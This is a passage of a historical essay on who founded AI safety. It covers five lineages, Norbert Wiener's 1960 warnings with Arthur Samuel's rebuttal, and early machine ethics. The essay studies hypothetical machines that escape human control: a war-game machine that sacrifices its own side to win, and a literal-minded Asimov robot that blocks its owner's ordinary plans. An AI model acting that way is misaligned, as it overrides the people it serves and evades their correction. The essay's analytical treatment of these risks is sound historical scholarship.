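# Who founded AI safety? Five rival lineages and what their origin stories do

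## What it means to found a field, and the five lineages of AI safety

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These harms include discrimination by hiring software, crashes by self-driving cars, and the loss of human control over machines that might one day occur. People who study one of these harms sometimes doubt that the others belong in the field. Scholars have only recently begun to write the field's history, and they name different founders.

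Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that AI safety "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both asked what would happen to people once machines became far more intelligent than them. In this account, the engineers came later, in 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the philosophers' fears into a list of technical tasks.

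In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) instead point to the field's "historical roots in systems engineering and safety practices". They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and saw the work on noisy data, constrained agents and hostile inputs as an extension of reliability engineering, control theory and cybersecurity. They suggest that talk of human extinction may have overshadowed decades of this engineering. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) give a third starting point in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They write that the dominant model of AI safety "descends from early cybernetic control theory", meaning the work of the mathematician Norbert Wiener in the 1940s.

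*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) gives two origins for AI safety in consecutive sentences. It traces the history of AI safety and AI ethics to technology ethics, science and technology studies and safety engineering, then places the "intellectual roots" of AI safety in Bostrom and Yudkowsky. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) says that AI safety, fair machine learning and the study of autonomous systems that work alongside people "lack a common origin".

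Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from different verbs. Originating with someone, having roots in something and descending from something are different relations, and evidence that would settle one may be irrelevant to another.

### The five lineages

A lineage here means a line of people, texts and institutions linked by a shared problem and acknowledged common predecessors. Participants and historians have proposed five lineages as the beginning of AI safety.

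Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, flourished from the 1940s to the 1960s. Its characteristic tool was the feedback loop, in which a system measures the gap between what it does and what it should do, and corrects itself. Wiener, the field's best-known figure, wrote in a 1960 paper of his fear that machines would pursue a purpose too efficiently for people to interrupt them.

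Machine ethics took shape as a research field in the 2000s, with roots in science fiction. Its researchers worry about machines that act on their own and face moral choices nobody made for them in advance. They try to build moral reasoning or moral constraints into the machine, either by writing an ethical theory as rules a program can follow or by training the program on cases.

Safety engineering, with formal verification and robustness research, is the oldest and least unified of the five lineages. Engineers developed its practices around aircraft, medicines and later computer networks, and they fear accidents and malfunctions. System safety treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisation. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated specification. Robustness means that a system keeps behaving correctly when its inputs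 are noisy, unfamiliar or chosen by an attacker. Dean and colleagues observe that researchers on autonomous systems inherited part of this culture from aerospace, where they had combined proofs with physical redundancy.

Fairness and accountability research studies discrimination, opacity and responsibility in automated systems already in use. Dean and colleagues write that awareness of bias in data-driven systems grew over the fifteen years before 2021, starting among data-mining researchers and echoing older complaints about biased computer systems. A workshop and then a dedicated conference followed. The field's methods include audits and statistical criteria, such as equal error rates across groups. Some of these criteria conflict, so no system can satisfy all of them.

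The existential-risk community formed around Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes in the 2000s. Its members fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They at first used decision theory and thought experiments about perfectly rational agents, but turned increasingly to experiments on real systems after about 2014. Much of their effort goes into alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers, its users, or people at large actually want.

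### Four ways to found something

"Founder" can mean at least four things. It can mean the person who first posed the field's question, for example by giving the first warning, or the person who developed the first methods that researchers went on to use. It can also mean the person who named the field, or the people who built its institutions, including the laboratories, conferences, grants and training that let it outlive those who started it.

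One person could do all four jobs, but in practice they often fall to different people. Social psychology, the study of how people influence one another's thoughts and actions, is an example. Plato and Aristotle posed its questions, and Émile Durkheim applied statistics to them in his 1897 study of suicide. Many accounts date the discipline from 1908, when William McDougall and Edward Ross each published a textbook with "social psychology" in its title. Others credit Floyd Allport, who helped make the subject an experimental discipline in the 1920s. Allport fits the fourth sense loosely, since his claim rests on experiments as much as on organisation. A historian who calls Durkheim the founder and one who calls Allport the founder may agree on every date.

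The senses also differ in what they confer. Being first to warn brings a reputation for foresight. Being first to develop the methods suggests that later researchers owe a debt, and perhaps that they should learn the older discipline before they improvise. Naming the field or building its institutions gives a group some standing to say what the field is for. Because of these differences, people who can establish a claim in one sense tend to extend it to another. They may go from "he saw it first" to "so the field is really about what he saw", which requires an argument beyond the date.

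### Origin myths and boundary work

Two ideas from the study of science help explain why people care about such claims. The first is the origin myth, a term the psychologist Franz Samelson applied in 1974 to histories of social psychology. Hilgard, Leary and McGuire (1991), in *The History of Psychology*, describe it as a story that purports to show how certain people and events founded or set precedents for a current theory, practice or field. Such stories belong to what historians call ceremonial history, which is written to honour and justify a discipline's present state. Critical historians try to establish how the discipline actually came about, even if the result is unflattering.

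An origin myth can mislead through selection even if all its dates are correct. The historian picks a present-day practice, finds earlier people who resemble its practitioners, and draws a line from them to the present. Hilgard and colleagues call this "point-to-point linedrawing" and object that it leaves out the more interesting circumstances around each point.

Their survey also gives an example of what a founding story can do. Edwin Boring's 1929 history of experimental psychology defined the subject as Wilhelm Wundt, the German psychologist usually credited with starting it, had understood it. A survey published in 1962 found that 75 per cent of undergraduate programmes with a course in the history of psychology used Boring's book as the main text. Later historians argued that Boring took the definition from another psychologist, Edward Titchener, who had misread Wundt. If they are right,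 generations of students learned limits to their discipline that were attributed to Wundt but that he had not set. At least one historian thinks this criticism is overdone and unfair to Boring's work in building the discipline. *A critical gaze and wistful glance at Handbook histories of social psychology* (Lubek and Apfelbaum, 2000) describes a similar case in social psychology, where a 1954 handbook chapter by Gordon Allport, Floyd's brother, became the standard history for researchers and apprentices and also gave them a definition of the field.

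The second idea is boundary work. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) noticed that philosophers had failed to find a clear way to separate science from everything else, while scientists made the distinction every day and gained authority, jobs and money by doing so. He used "boundary-work" to mean attributing selected characteristics to science to set it apart from a rival activity.

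Gieryn's Victorian example is the physicist John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when public support for research was meagre. Tyndall had two competitors for public esteem, the Church and the practical engineers. He presented science as empirical and useful when he contrasted it with religion, but as pure and theoretical when he contrasted it with engineering, since steam engines and telegraphs were plainly useful too. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, because science is both, and Tyndall chose whichever true description suited the occasion.

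The other case from Gieryn that bears on AI safety is phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal mental faculties. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh its champion, George Combe, wanted recognition as a scientist. Anatomists kept him from getting a university chair, a section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science, or the use of certain lecture halls. Yet some phrenological ideas later entered respectable physiological psychology without Combe. So a discipline can adopt a rival's ideas while excluding the rival, and a history later written by its members may not mention where those ideas came from.

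Gieryn expected boundary work when a profession wants to expand into territory that others claim, monopolise authority by treating rivals as amateurs or impostors, or protect its autonomy by blaming outsiders for the consequences of its work. He also expected it between specialties within science. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) applies the idea to the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics, where the boundary determines who counts as doing "real" safety, which venues confer status and which problems deserve funding.

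In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a long-time member of the existential-risk community writes that the community adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to try to make its concerns respectable by broadening them to include problems such as preventing self-driving car crashes. Others later popularised "AI existential safety" to stop the dilution. The writer offers the motive as a personal view, and one memory cannot establish what a whole community intended. Still, the account fits Tyndall's pattern, in which people draw a field's border widely when they need legitimacy and more narrowly when they need to be distinct.

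### What would settle a founding claim

A story can be true even if it is useful to the people who tell it. Each sense of founding requires different evidence.

| Sense of founding | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | A dated text that states the danger in terms close to the present concern | An earlier text, or a closer reading on which the author feared something else |
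| First methods | A technique in current use, with a documented path back to its supposed source | Independent invention, or a technique that only looks alike |
| The name | Early uses in print, and signs that later users took the term from them | Unconnected uses, or uses with another meaning |
| Institutions | Founding documents, budgets, staff and students | An institution that took up its present purpose only later |

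The last row matters for Yudkowsky's institute. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) records that the institute set out in 2000 to build advanced AI that would be safe, and only later turned to studying the dangers of such a system. The date of that change is unclear. Anyone who dates the field from the institute's opening therefore has to decide whether trying to build superintelligence safely already counted as AI safety. It probably did, in some sense, but the founding date alone does not show it.

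Claims about inheritance are harder to prove than claims about priority. Someone can be the first to warn of a problem and still found nothing, if nobody reads the warning or later researchers work the problem out for themselves. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how concepts from one subfield can be "rediscovered" in another, without citation, when groups work side by side without engaging with each other. Evidence of descent would include citations from the period, letters, shared teachers, or people who moved from one group to the other. A citation added decades later is weaker evidence, because it may be a courtesy to a predecessor whom researchers have only recently chosen. Shared vocabulary is weaker still. Hilgard and colleagues cite a historian's doubt that words such as "motivation" and "stimulus" meant the same thing to psychologists of different periods, and the same doubt applies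 to "safety" and "control".

By this standard, the histories at the start of this section have rather little evidence behind them, and each appears as background in a paper about something else. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh show that much published work resembles older engineering, but later researchers may have reinvented the same ideas. They searched for papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" was bound to bring in a lot of engineering. They also acknowledge leaving out the online forums where the existential-risk community does much of its arguing. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, which is good evidence that the two groups work apart now. But the papers they studied date from 2020 to 2025 and cannot show who began either group. Wang and colleagues go from Wiener's 1948 book to the training of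 language models on human ratings, a technique they date to 2017, and name no one in between.

### Who makes the claim

An explicit founding claim is one that members of a lineage make in print for themselves or their predecessors, and an attributed claim is one that other people make for them. An explicit claim shows how a group sees itself, but readers may suspect the group of self-interest. That suspicion doesn't apply to attributed claims, though these may serve the interests of the people who make them.

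Cybernetics is credited with founding AI safety by later writers. Wiener died in 1964, long before the field had that name. Freethink credits him with the first warning in its headline, *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. Victor Zhenyi Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the existential strand of AI safety to early cybernetics and Wiener's 1960 essay, and treats conventional safety science as a separate source of the word's meaning in policy. Wang and colleagues credit Wiener with the model of control that they want researchers to move beyond. Wiener is thus said to have inspired both people who fear losing control of machines and people who train machines to behave, but only the first attribution is favorable.

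Machine ethics has the weakest claim to founding AI safety, and no machine ethicist seems to have made that claim outright. *History of AI Risk Thought*, on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, finds "the first concerns with AI safety" in the Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 short story by the novelist Isaac Asimov, whom machine ethicists might count as a predecessor. Burden groups the same laws with *Frankenstein*, among old fears of creations that turn on their makers.

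Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make an outright founding claim for safety engineering in their "historical roots" passage. They are researchers in informatics and philosophy who want the field to be more inclusive, so the claim comes more from advocates of the engineering tradition than from its senior figures. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses the label "The Engineering Conception" for the related view that AI safety is simply a branch of safety engineering. That view is a definition, so the field's history doesn't settle whether it is right.

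Fairness and accountability researchers mostly do not claim the title of founder, and some want nothing to do with it. *Whose Safety?* (2026), on anti-Blackness and AI, takes up Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's argument that the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement connect to a second wave of eugenics, and finds it "no surprise" that a field with such ties neglects discrimination. This origin story is meant to discredit the field, but it has the same weakness as flattering ones, because a field's ancestry does not by itself explain what its members now choose to study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against attributing malicious intent to the field's foundational figures, though they defend criticism based on careful research. The nearest thing to a founding claim is in a blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute, which credits mixed teams of computer scientists, social scientists,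 philosophers and others with building the tools for auditing AI models and probing them for weaknesses, but not with founding the field.

The existential-risk community explicitly claims to have founded a field, but a smaller one than outsiders credit it with. Burden starts with Alan Turing's speculations in 1950, dates the first formal work to Yudkowsky and Bostrom in the 2000s, and calls the resulting field "AI existential safety", meaning the prevention of AI risks at least as grave as human extinction. Roytburg and Miller, who want to bring safety and ethics research together, make the larger claim that AI safety as a whole originated with Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Bo and colleagues make a weaker version of that claim.

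## Norbert Wiener and the warnings from cybernetics

Norbert Wiener was born in 1894, entered university at eleven and earned a Harvard doctorate at eighteen. He taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919. During the Second World War he tried to work out how a gun could hit a fast-moving aircraft, which led him to the science he named in *Cybernetics* (1948).

### The feedback loop

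A shell takes time to reach an aeroplane, so the gunner has to aim where the plane will be. *This month in History* (2026), from the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society, explains that this requires a system that predicts, learns from its errors and keeps correcting itself. Wiener saw the same process in a person reaching for a cup of coffee.

A thermostat is a simpler case. A unit that can heat or cool a room has a target of 20 degrees, and the room is at 17. Once an hour the unit measures the gap and changes the temperature by that amount, so after an hour the room is at 20 and stays there. If the thermometer's readings arrive an hour late, the unit reads 17 and adds three degrees, which brings the room to 20. At the next step it still reads 17, so it adds three more. The room goes through 17, 20, 23, 23, 20 and 17 degrees, then repeats the cycle indefinitely.

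That unit's information is old, although its parts work and its target is correct. A wrong target causes a different problem, because if someone sets the dial to 30 by mistake, a working loop will heat the room to 30. In 1960 Wiener worried about both faults in machines much faster than a thermostat and much harder to understand.

### The 1960 essay

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* began as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and appeared in *Science* in May 1960. Wiener opened with an opinion he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He wanted readers to reject this opinion entirely because it gave people false comfort. They reasoned that if machines cannot be original, their makers can step in and change course at any time. On these grounds they had dismissed Samuel Butler, the Victorian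 writer who predicted that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener replied that the machines of Butler's day had only power, while the new ones could to some degree think and communicate.

Wiener granted that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but he denied that they would necessarily understand it in time. A machine may finish its task long before anyone works out what it was doing, and criticism that comes afterwards is useless, like braking after hitting a wall. The argument depends only on the machine being faster than its operators, and Wiener said explicitly that it holds even for machines that do not surpass human intelligence.

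His evidence was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The program scored each legal move with a weighted sum of factors such as command of the board, mobility and the number of pieces. A program with fixed weights plays rigidly, and a trick that beats it once will always beat it. Samuel's program also reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the ones it had won.

Wiener's later book *God and Golem, Inc.* gives an example in which the weights for command, mobility and pieces might be 10, 3 and 2 instead of 9, 4 and 4. Suppose one move rates 2 on all three, while another rates 3 for command, 1 for mobility and 0 for pieces. With weights of 9, 4 and 4, the moves score 34 and 31, so the program plays the first. With 10, 3 and 2, they score 30 and 33, so it plays the second, though no programmer chose that move.

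Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, such machines were markedly better than the people who had programmed them, though still clumsy in the endgame. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. That is a strong phrase for a program anyone could switch off. Samuel could no longer predict its moves, but in checkers the worst that could happen was losing the game. In Wiener's other examples, people must predict what a machine will do to know when to stop it.

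The gravest of these is nuclear war. Wiener thought learning machines would probably help decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, as officers do. If the game's rules for victory differ from what a country wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" by sacrificing the country's survival.

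Wiener then compared the problem to slavery. He wrote that slavery is both cruel and self-contradictory, because the master wants a slave who is intelligent and obedient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Clever Greek slaves, he supposed, must often have dominated duller Roman owners. This is probably the weakest step in the essay, because the Greek slaves had wishes of their own and Wiener gives no reason to think a machine would. The objection does not apply to the milder claim that a master cannot fully check the methods of a servant clever enough to choose his own.

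Wiener next returns to feedback, arguing that people need information as well as power to steer anything. He compares the lack of information to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. An operator with a working off switch is no better placed if he does not know when to use it. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory has both of the thermostat's faults, since its target is output when the owner wants profit, and he learns of the problem late. The case is milder than the later thought experiment about a machine that turns the world into paperclips, because the owner loses only his money and could have stopped the factory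 at any time.

These cases led Wiener to write the sentence that alignment researchers now value most. He wrote that if people use a machine that acts too quickly and irrevocably for them to interrupt, they must first make certain that the goal they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire". Readers who see only the second half of the sentence will miss that it is about machines people cannot interrupt. If people can watch and correct a machine, a rough statement of purpose may be enough, because they can refine it as they go.

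Wiener illustrated the danger with stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener expected such results wherever two agents foreign to each other work together and one has told the other only part of the purpose. He ended by arguing that science moves too slowly for any single scientist to see where it is going, and that it is naive to assume that the faster people adopt new powers, the better.

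### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic" and has no will. He added that nothing comes out of it that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes the words "Wiener to the contrary" in its quotation of the same sentence. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from those by rules the programmer also supplied. In his view, a machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed, and anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

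Four years later, the magazine writer Gilbert Burck set out the same position at greater length in *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964). According to Burck, Samuel fully expected programs that would modify their own rules and machines that would design more powerful machines. He thought people would still stay in charge, because they would first have to understand how to tell a machine to do such things. On this view, a machine could seem cleverer than people only if its makers were in fact cleverer than it.

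Samuel's own results make his slogan harder to defend. He wrote in the abstract of his 1959 paper on the program that he had given it the rules of checkers, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. He had not specified the features' weights, or even whether each one counted for or against a player. Using the learning method he had written, the program worked out the weights through play and learned to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours.

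Wiener answered the objection directly in *God and Golem, Inc.* He agreed that in one sense the designer had built in everything the machine did. But if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it, and for a time he lost rather consistently. (Wiener adds that Samuel was no expert and won again after some practice. Burck has the program still beating him in 1964.)

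Samuel and Wiener used "put in" differently. Samuel meant that everything a program does is caused by the instructions and data people gave it, which is as true of today's learning systems as it was of his. Wiener meant that the programmer cannot always predict what will come out, which is also true. People who want to prevent an accident need to predict what the program will do, so accepting Samuel's point doesn't make them any safer. Wiener's emphasis on originality was not unusual. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, finds that early pattern recognition researchers often justified machine learning by its apparent capacity for originality.

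Samuel's remarks about the will also don't apply to most of Wiener's essay. Neither the bottle factory nor the war machine has a will, and Wiener doesn't need one to explain the harm they do. Each pursues its stated goal, including any steps needed to reach it, and that goal is the wrong one. Only the comparison with slavery seems to need something like a will, and Samuel has the better argument on that point.

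Samuel allowed one apparent exception. As Burck reports it, someone might build a machine as complex as the brain, with connections that strengthen themselves after successful responses, and it might act independently of people. Samuel thought this about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. He added that people's control over a mechanical brain would grow only as fast as their understanding of it.

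Nobody has copied the brain, so strictly speaking Samuel's prediction has not been proved wrong. But today's most capable AI systems are artificial neural networks, whose connection strengths come from training. Their developers used large amounts of data and computing power without first working out how thinking works, and they still cannot explain much of what the systems do. In chess, programs that learned by playing against themselves now beat every human player, including the people who built them. Samuel's rule that the maker must be cleverer than the machine no longer holds in any ordinary sense of "cleverer".

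Samuel himself didn't change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. That verdict was reasonable for most computers of 1981, which did what programmers had written line by line, but less so for learning machines, which were still mostly confined to laboratories.

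### Weapons, jobs and *God and Golem, Inc.*

Wiener's first public protest was about the people who would use weapons, not about clever machines. In January 1947 *The Atlantic* printed his letter to a scientist at an aircraft company, refusing a request for a copy of one of his wartime reports. Wiener wrote that, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, scientists could not assume that handing over information was an innocent act, and that he did not expect to publish any more work that might do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists.

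Wiener also warned of unemployment. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, he wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that the coming one would devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, to warn him about factories almost without workers. He told Reuther that he had turned down a large company's request for advice on automatic control, and he offered to help the union prepare instead. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he predicted unemployment worse than that of the 1930s. Unemployment came nowhere near that level in the following decades, and this remains his clearest failed forecast.

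In the same year as the Reuther letter, an editor at *The New York Times* asked Wiener for an article on the age of machines, then rejected two drafts. The surviving draft, which Pessimists Archive quotes, already contains the argument about purpose, that machines will do what people actually ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do". So Wiener had the idea more than ten years before the *Science* essay. The earlier date helps the claim that his warning came first, but the newspaper never ran the article, so it can have influenced very few people.

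Wiener grew more worried over time. Samuel points to a 1952 paper in which Wiener saw no reason why the machine age should not bring great prosperity. Wiener thought then that computers would always be far simpler than brains, and that the danger lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings". By 1960 he was more alarmed, probably in part because of Samuel's own checkers program, which is central to both the essay and the book that followed.

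*God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) is a short book on three subjects that Wiener thought touched on religion: machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and the division of work between machines and people. It gives a harsher version of the war game, in which a machine programmed for victory may win by exterminating its own side unless the definition of victory includes survival. Wiener also attacked "gadget worshipers", who admire machines partly because they can blame a machine for a terrible decision. He compared this to giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges.

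Two passages bear closely on current arguments. In the first, Wiener considered "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, for example by making a pump empty itself instead of exploding. He thought they were useful against dangers that engineers already understand, but of very little value against other dangers. He gave the example of a remote danger of "extermination" for the human race, which people would notice too late unless they had studied society very carefully.

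The other passage concerns translation. Nobody could write down complete rules for a good translation, so Wiener proposed that an expert human translator should teach the machine, as a schoolteacher corrects pupils. The machine might also offer several versions of a sentence for a human critic to choose from. He wanted people to stay involved in medical diagnosis for similar reasons, and warned that a closed system would sooner or later cause many deaths.

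Wiener called overpopulation "by far the most serious danger" facing mankind at the time, and his book should not be read mainly as a warning about extinction by machine. In U.S. News & World Report's interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, published weeks before he died in March 1964, he traced the danger from computers to intellectual laziness. He said that if people let machines become smarter than they are, the result would be suicide, not assassination. He considered a robot takeover of the earth science fiction, unless people chose to leave everything to the machine. He estimated that only about a tenth of computer use was intelligent. He also said that society could no longer value a man by the job he did.

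### Who claims Wiener

Alignment researchers have deliberately taken up the passage. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) cites the 1960 essay. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, part of an online text on AI safety, has a timeline that places "Wiener control problem" between Alan Turing in 1950 and the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, though the label came later and does not appear in the essay. On LessWrong, a forum of the existential-risk community, the post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* sets Wiener's words beside Yudkowsky's writing on wishes. The writer is struck by the overlap, which suggests that the similarity was noticed afterward and that the ideas were not taken from Wiener.

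The American philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum argues that Wiener founded computer ethics, the study of moral questions raised by computing, and many later introductions to the subject repeat the claim. Bynum relies mainly on *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he finds an account of what human life is for, principles of justice and a way of applying them to new technology. On this reading, unemployment, disability, war and the responsibilities of scientists all belong to one subject. The phrase "computer ethics" came from another philosopher, Walter Maner, in the 1970s, and Bynum accepts that for decades few people recognised what Wiener had done. Bynum's argument therefore supports crediting Wiener with the first warning and perhaps the first methods, but not with the name or the institutions. Most people in computer ethics also do not call their work AI safety.

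Authors who draw on cybernetics today tend to make broader or more technical claims. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces machine intelligence, rather than its safety, to Wiener. It describes him as arguably the first to study intelligence as a whole system, and credits his movement with influencing nearly all the pioneers of computing. One of its examples is Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 mathematical model of a neuron. Wiener's *Cybernetics* came out five years later, so any influence on their model must have come through conversation or earlier papers.

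For safety in particular, Wang and colleagues make the fullest case, and it is a critical one. They see the old feedback loop in the training of language models on human ratings. A second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly, so the gap between its answers and the approved ones shrinks. They put newer variants, such as training against a written list of principles, in the same family. They accept that the approach works well for a fixed model, but object that a system able to modify itself may pass every test today and then become a different system, and the earlier results would not show how that new system behaves.

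*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) cites the same resemblance as a reason to develop a cybernetics for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It describes the model that scores answers as a regulator of the model that gives them. If so, alignment can be no better than the regulator's accuracy and coverage allow, and researchers would gain more by improving the regulator than by enlarging the model it regulates. The paper also warns that an agent's representation of its goal may drift during a long task, even if the goal was right at the start.

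None of these writers explicitly credits cybernetics with founding AI safety. A defender could make a better case than they do by starting from Wiener's translation machine. In that example, a machine learns from a person's judgments of its attempts at a task whose standard of success no one can write down. This is much closer to training on human ratings than a thermostat is. The case still lacks a documented path from the book to the later technique. There is reason to doubt that one exists, because John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, deliberately kept the new field apart from cybernetics.

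## Machine ethics: building moral reasoning into machines

Wiener told people to be sure of the purpose they put into a machine, but he did not say how to write that purpose down, which machine ethicists later tried to do. Anderson and Anderson's 2011 collection *Machine Ethics* separates this work from ethics for people who use machines. In that older field, users must make sure nobody misuses the machine, while in machine ethics the machine needs ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving dilemmas, that it can apply without its users.

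### From Asimov to a research field

Accounts of machine ethics usually start with Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), whose robots follow three laws. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. The philosopher James Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, points out that a robot that took the first law literally might leave its owner to prevent harm elsewhere in the world, or block many of the owner's plans because they carry some risk.

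Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, objects to ranking Asimov's laws. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with her and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, she says that no duty should always come first, because a stronger one may override it in a particular case. Michael Anderson adds that Asimov seemed to spend more time on the laws' weaknesses than on defending them.

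The science journalist Mitchell Waldrop used the phrase "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987. He argued that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers meant them to, so people should think about those values explicitly. He saw a possible method in the work of Jaime Carbonell, an AI researcher whose programs followed hierarchies of goals. Waldrop thought the hard part would be stating the ethical goals precisely. In 1992 the philosopher Peter Danielson published *Artificial Morality*, which included programs that played simple games of cooperation and betrayal.

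In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin Allen (2010) recalls that he took the problem from a leading AI researcher's list of topics on which philosophers could help. In 2000 he and two colleagues proposed a moral Turing test, in which a judge reads paired descriptions of what a person and a machine did. In one version of the test, the machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. They saw that this standard might be too low, since people often behave badly.

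Meetings turned these scattered efforts into a field. In 2002, in Baden-Baden, Germany, Iva Smit, a consultant, and Wendell Wallach of Yale began a series of symposia on decision making in people and machines. The Andersons and the computer scientist Chris Armen presented a paper at a workshop in San Jose in 2004, and the next year the Andersons co-chaired a symposium on machine ethics for AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers. The symposium's contents list has 19 papers, on subjects that include a utilitarian robot, formal logics of obligation and the legal status of a nonbiological machine (AAAI, 2005). *The status of machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) describes the symposium as an effort by computer scientists and philosophers to clarify what the new field was.

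Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* appeared in 2009. According to an old version of Wikipedia's *Machine ethics*, Oxford University Press advertised it as "the first book" on the challenge of building artificial moral agents, though Danielson's earlier work gives grounds to dispute that. The book distinguishes operational morality, in which designers foresee the situations and choose the values themselves, from functional morality, in which the machine can assess and respond to some moral features of a situation. Wallach and Allen thought engineers would have to move from the first to the second as machines worked with less human supervision.

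### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor's classification, first published in 2006, gave the field its common vocabulary. In it, an ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. A computerised watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Moor's more serious example is the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need for slave boys to ride in races.

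An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety or security features. Moor's examples are cash machines that must pay out the right amount and aircraft devices that warn pilots when they are near the ground. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* extends the category to the blunt plastic knife that comes with airline food.

An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a range of situations, work out what should be done, and find a resolution when principles conflict. Moor thought Asimov's fictional robots were explicit ethical agents, and that machine ethicists should aim to build them. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adults do. Moor thought this was too high a goal, at least for now.

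He answered several objections by comparison with chess programs, which play well without consciousness or free will if they get the right information and process it properly. He found it harder to answer the objection that ethics often depends on common sense, because the computers of 2007 had very little. He therefore expected explicit agents to succeed only in limited settings, such as distributing aid after a hurricane.

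Moor's second category contains much of what engineers already called safety, such as ground-proximity alarms, which they can fit without a theory of right and wrong. Machine ethics researchers made a distinctive bet that designers could not foresee enough situations to rely on such devices, and that machines would need something more general.

### Top-down and bottom-up

In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit describe the main ways to build moral reasoning into machines. In a top-down approach, programmers encode an ethical theory and the program uses it to rank the available actions. In a bottom-up approach, the program acquires its behaviour through learning or simulated evolution, somewhat as children develop a sense of morality.

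The Andersons and Armen built a top-down program called Jeremy, after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. For each person an action affects, the user estimates the pleasure on a scale from 2 to −2 and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results. Suppose an outing is very likely to delight one person (2 × 0.8) and slightly annoy another (−1 × 0.8), for a total of 0.8. If staying in is somewhat likely to please each of them a little (1 × 0.5 each), its total is 1.0, so Jeremy recommends staying in.

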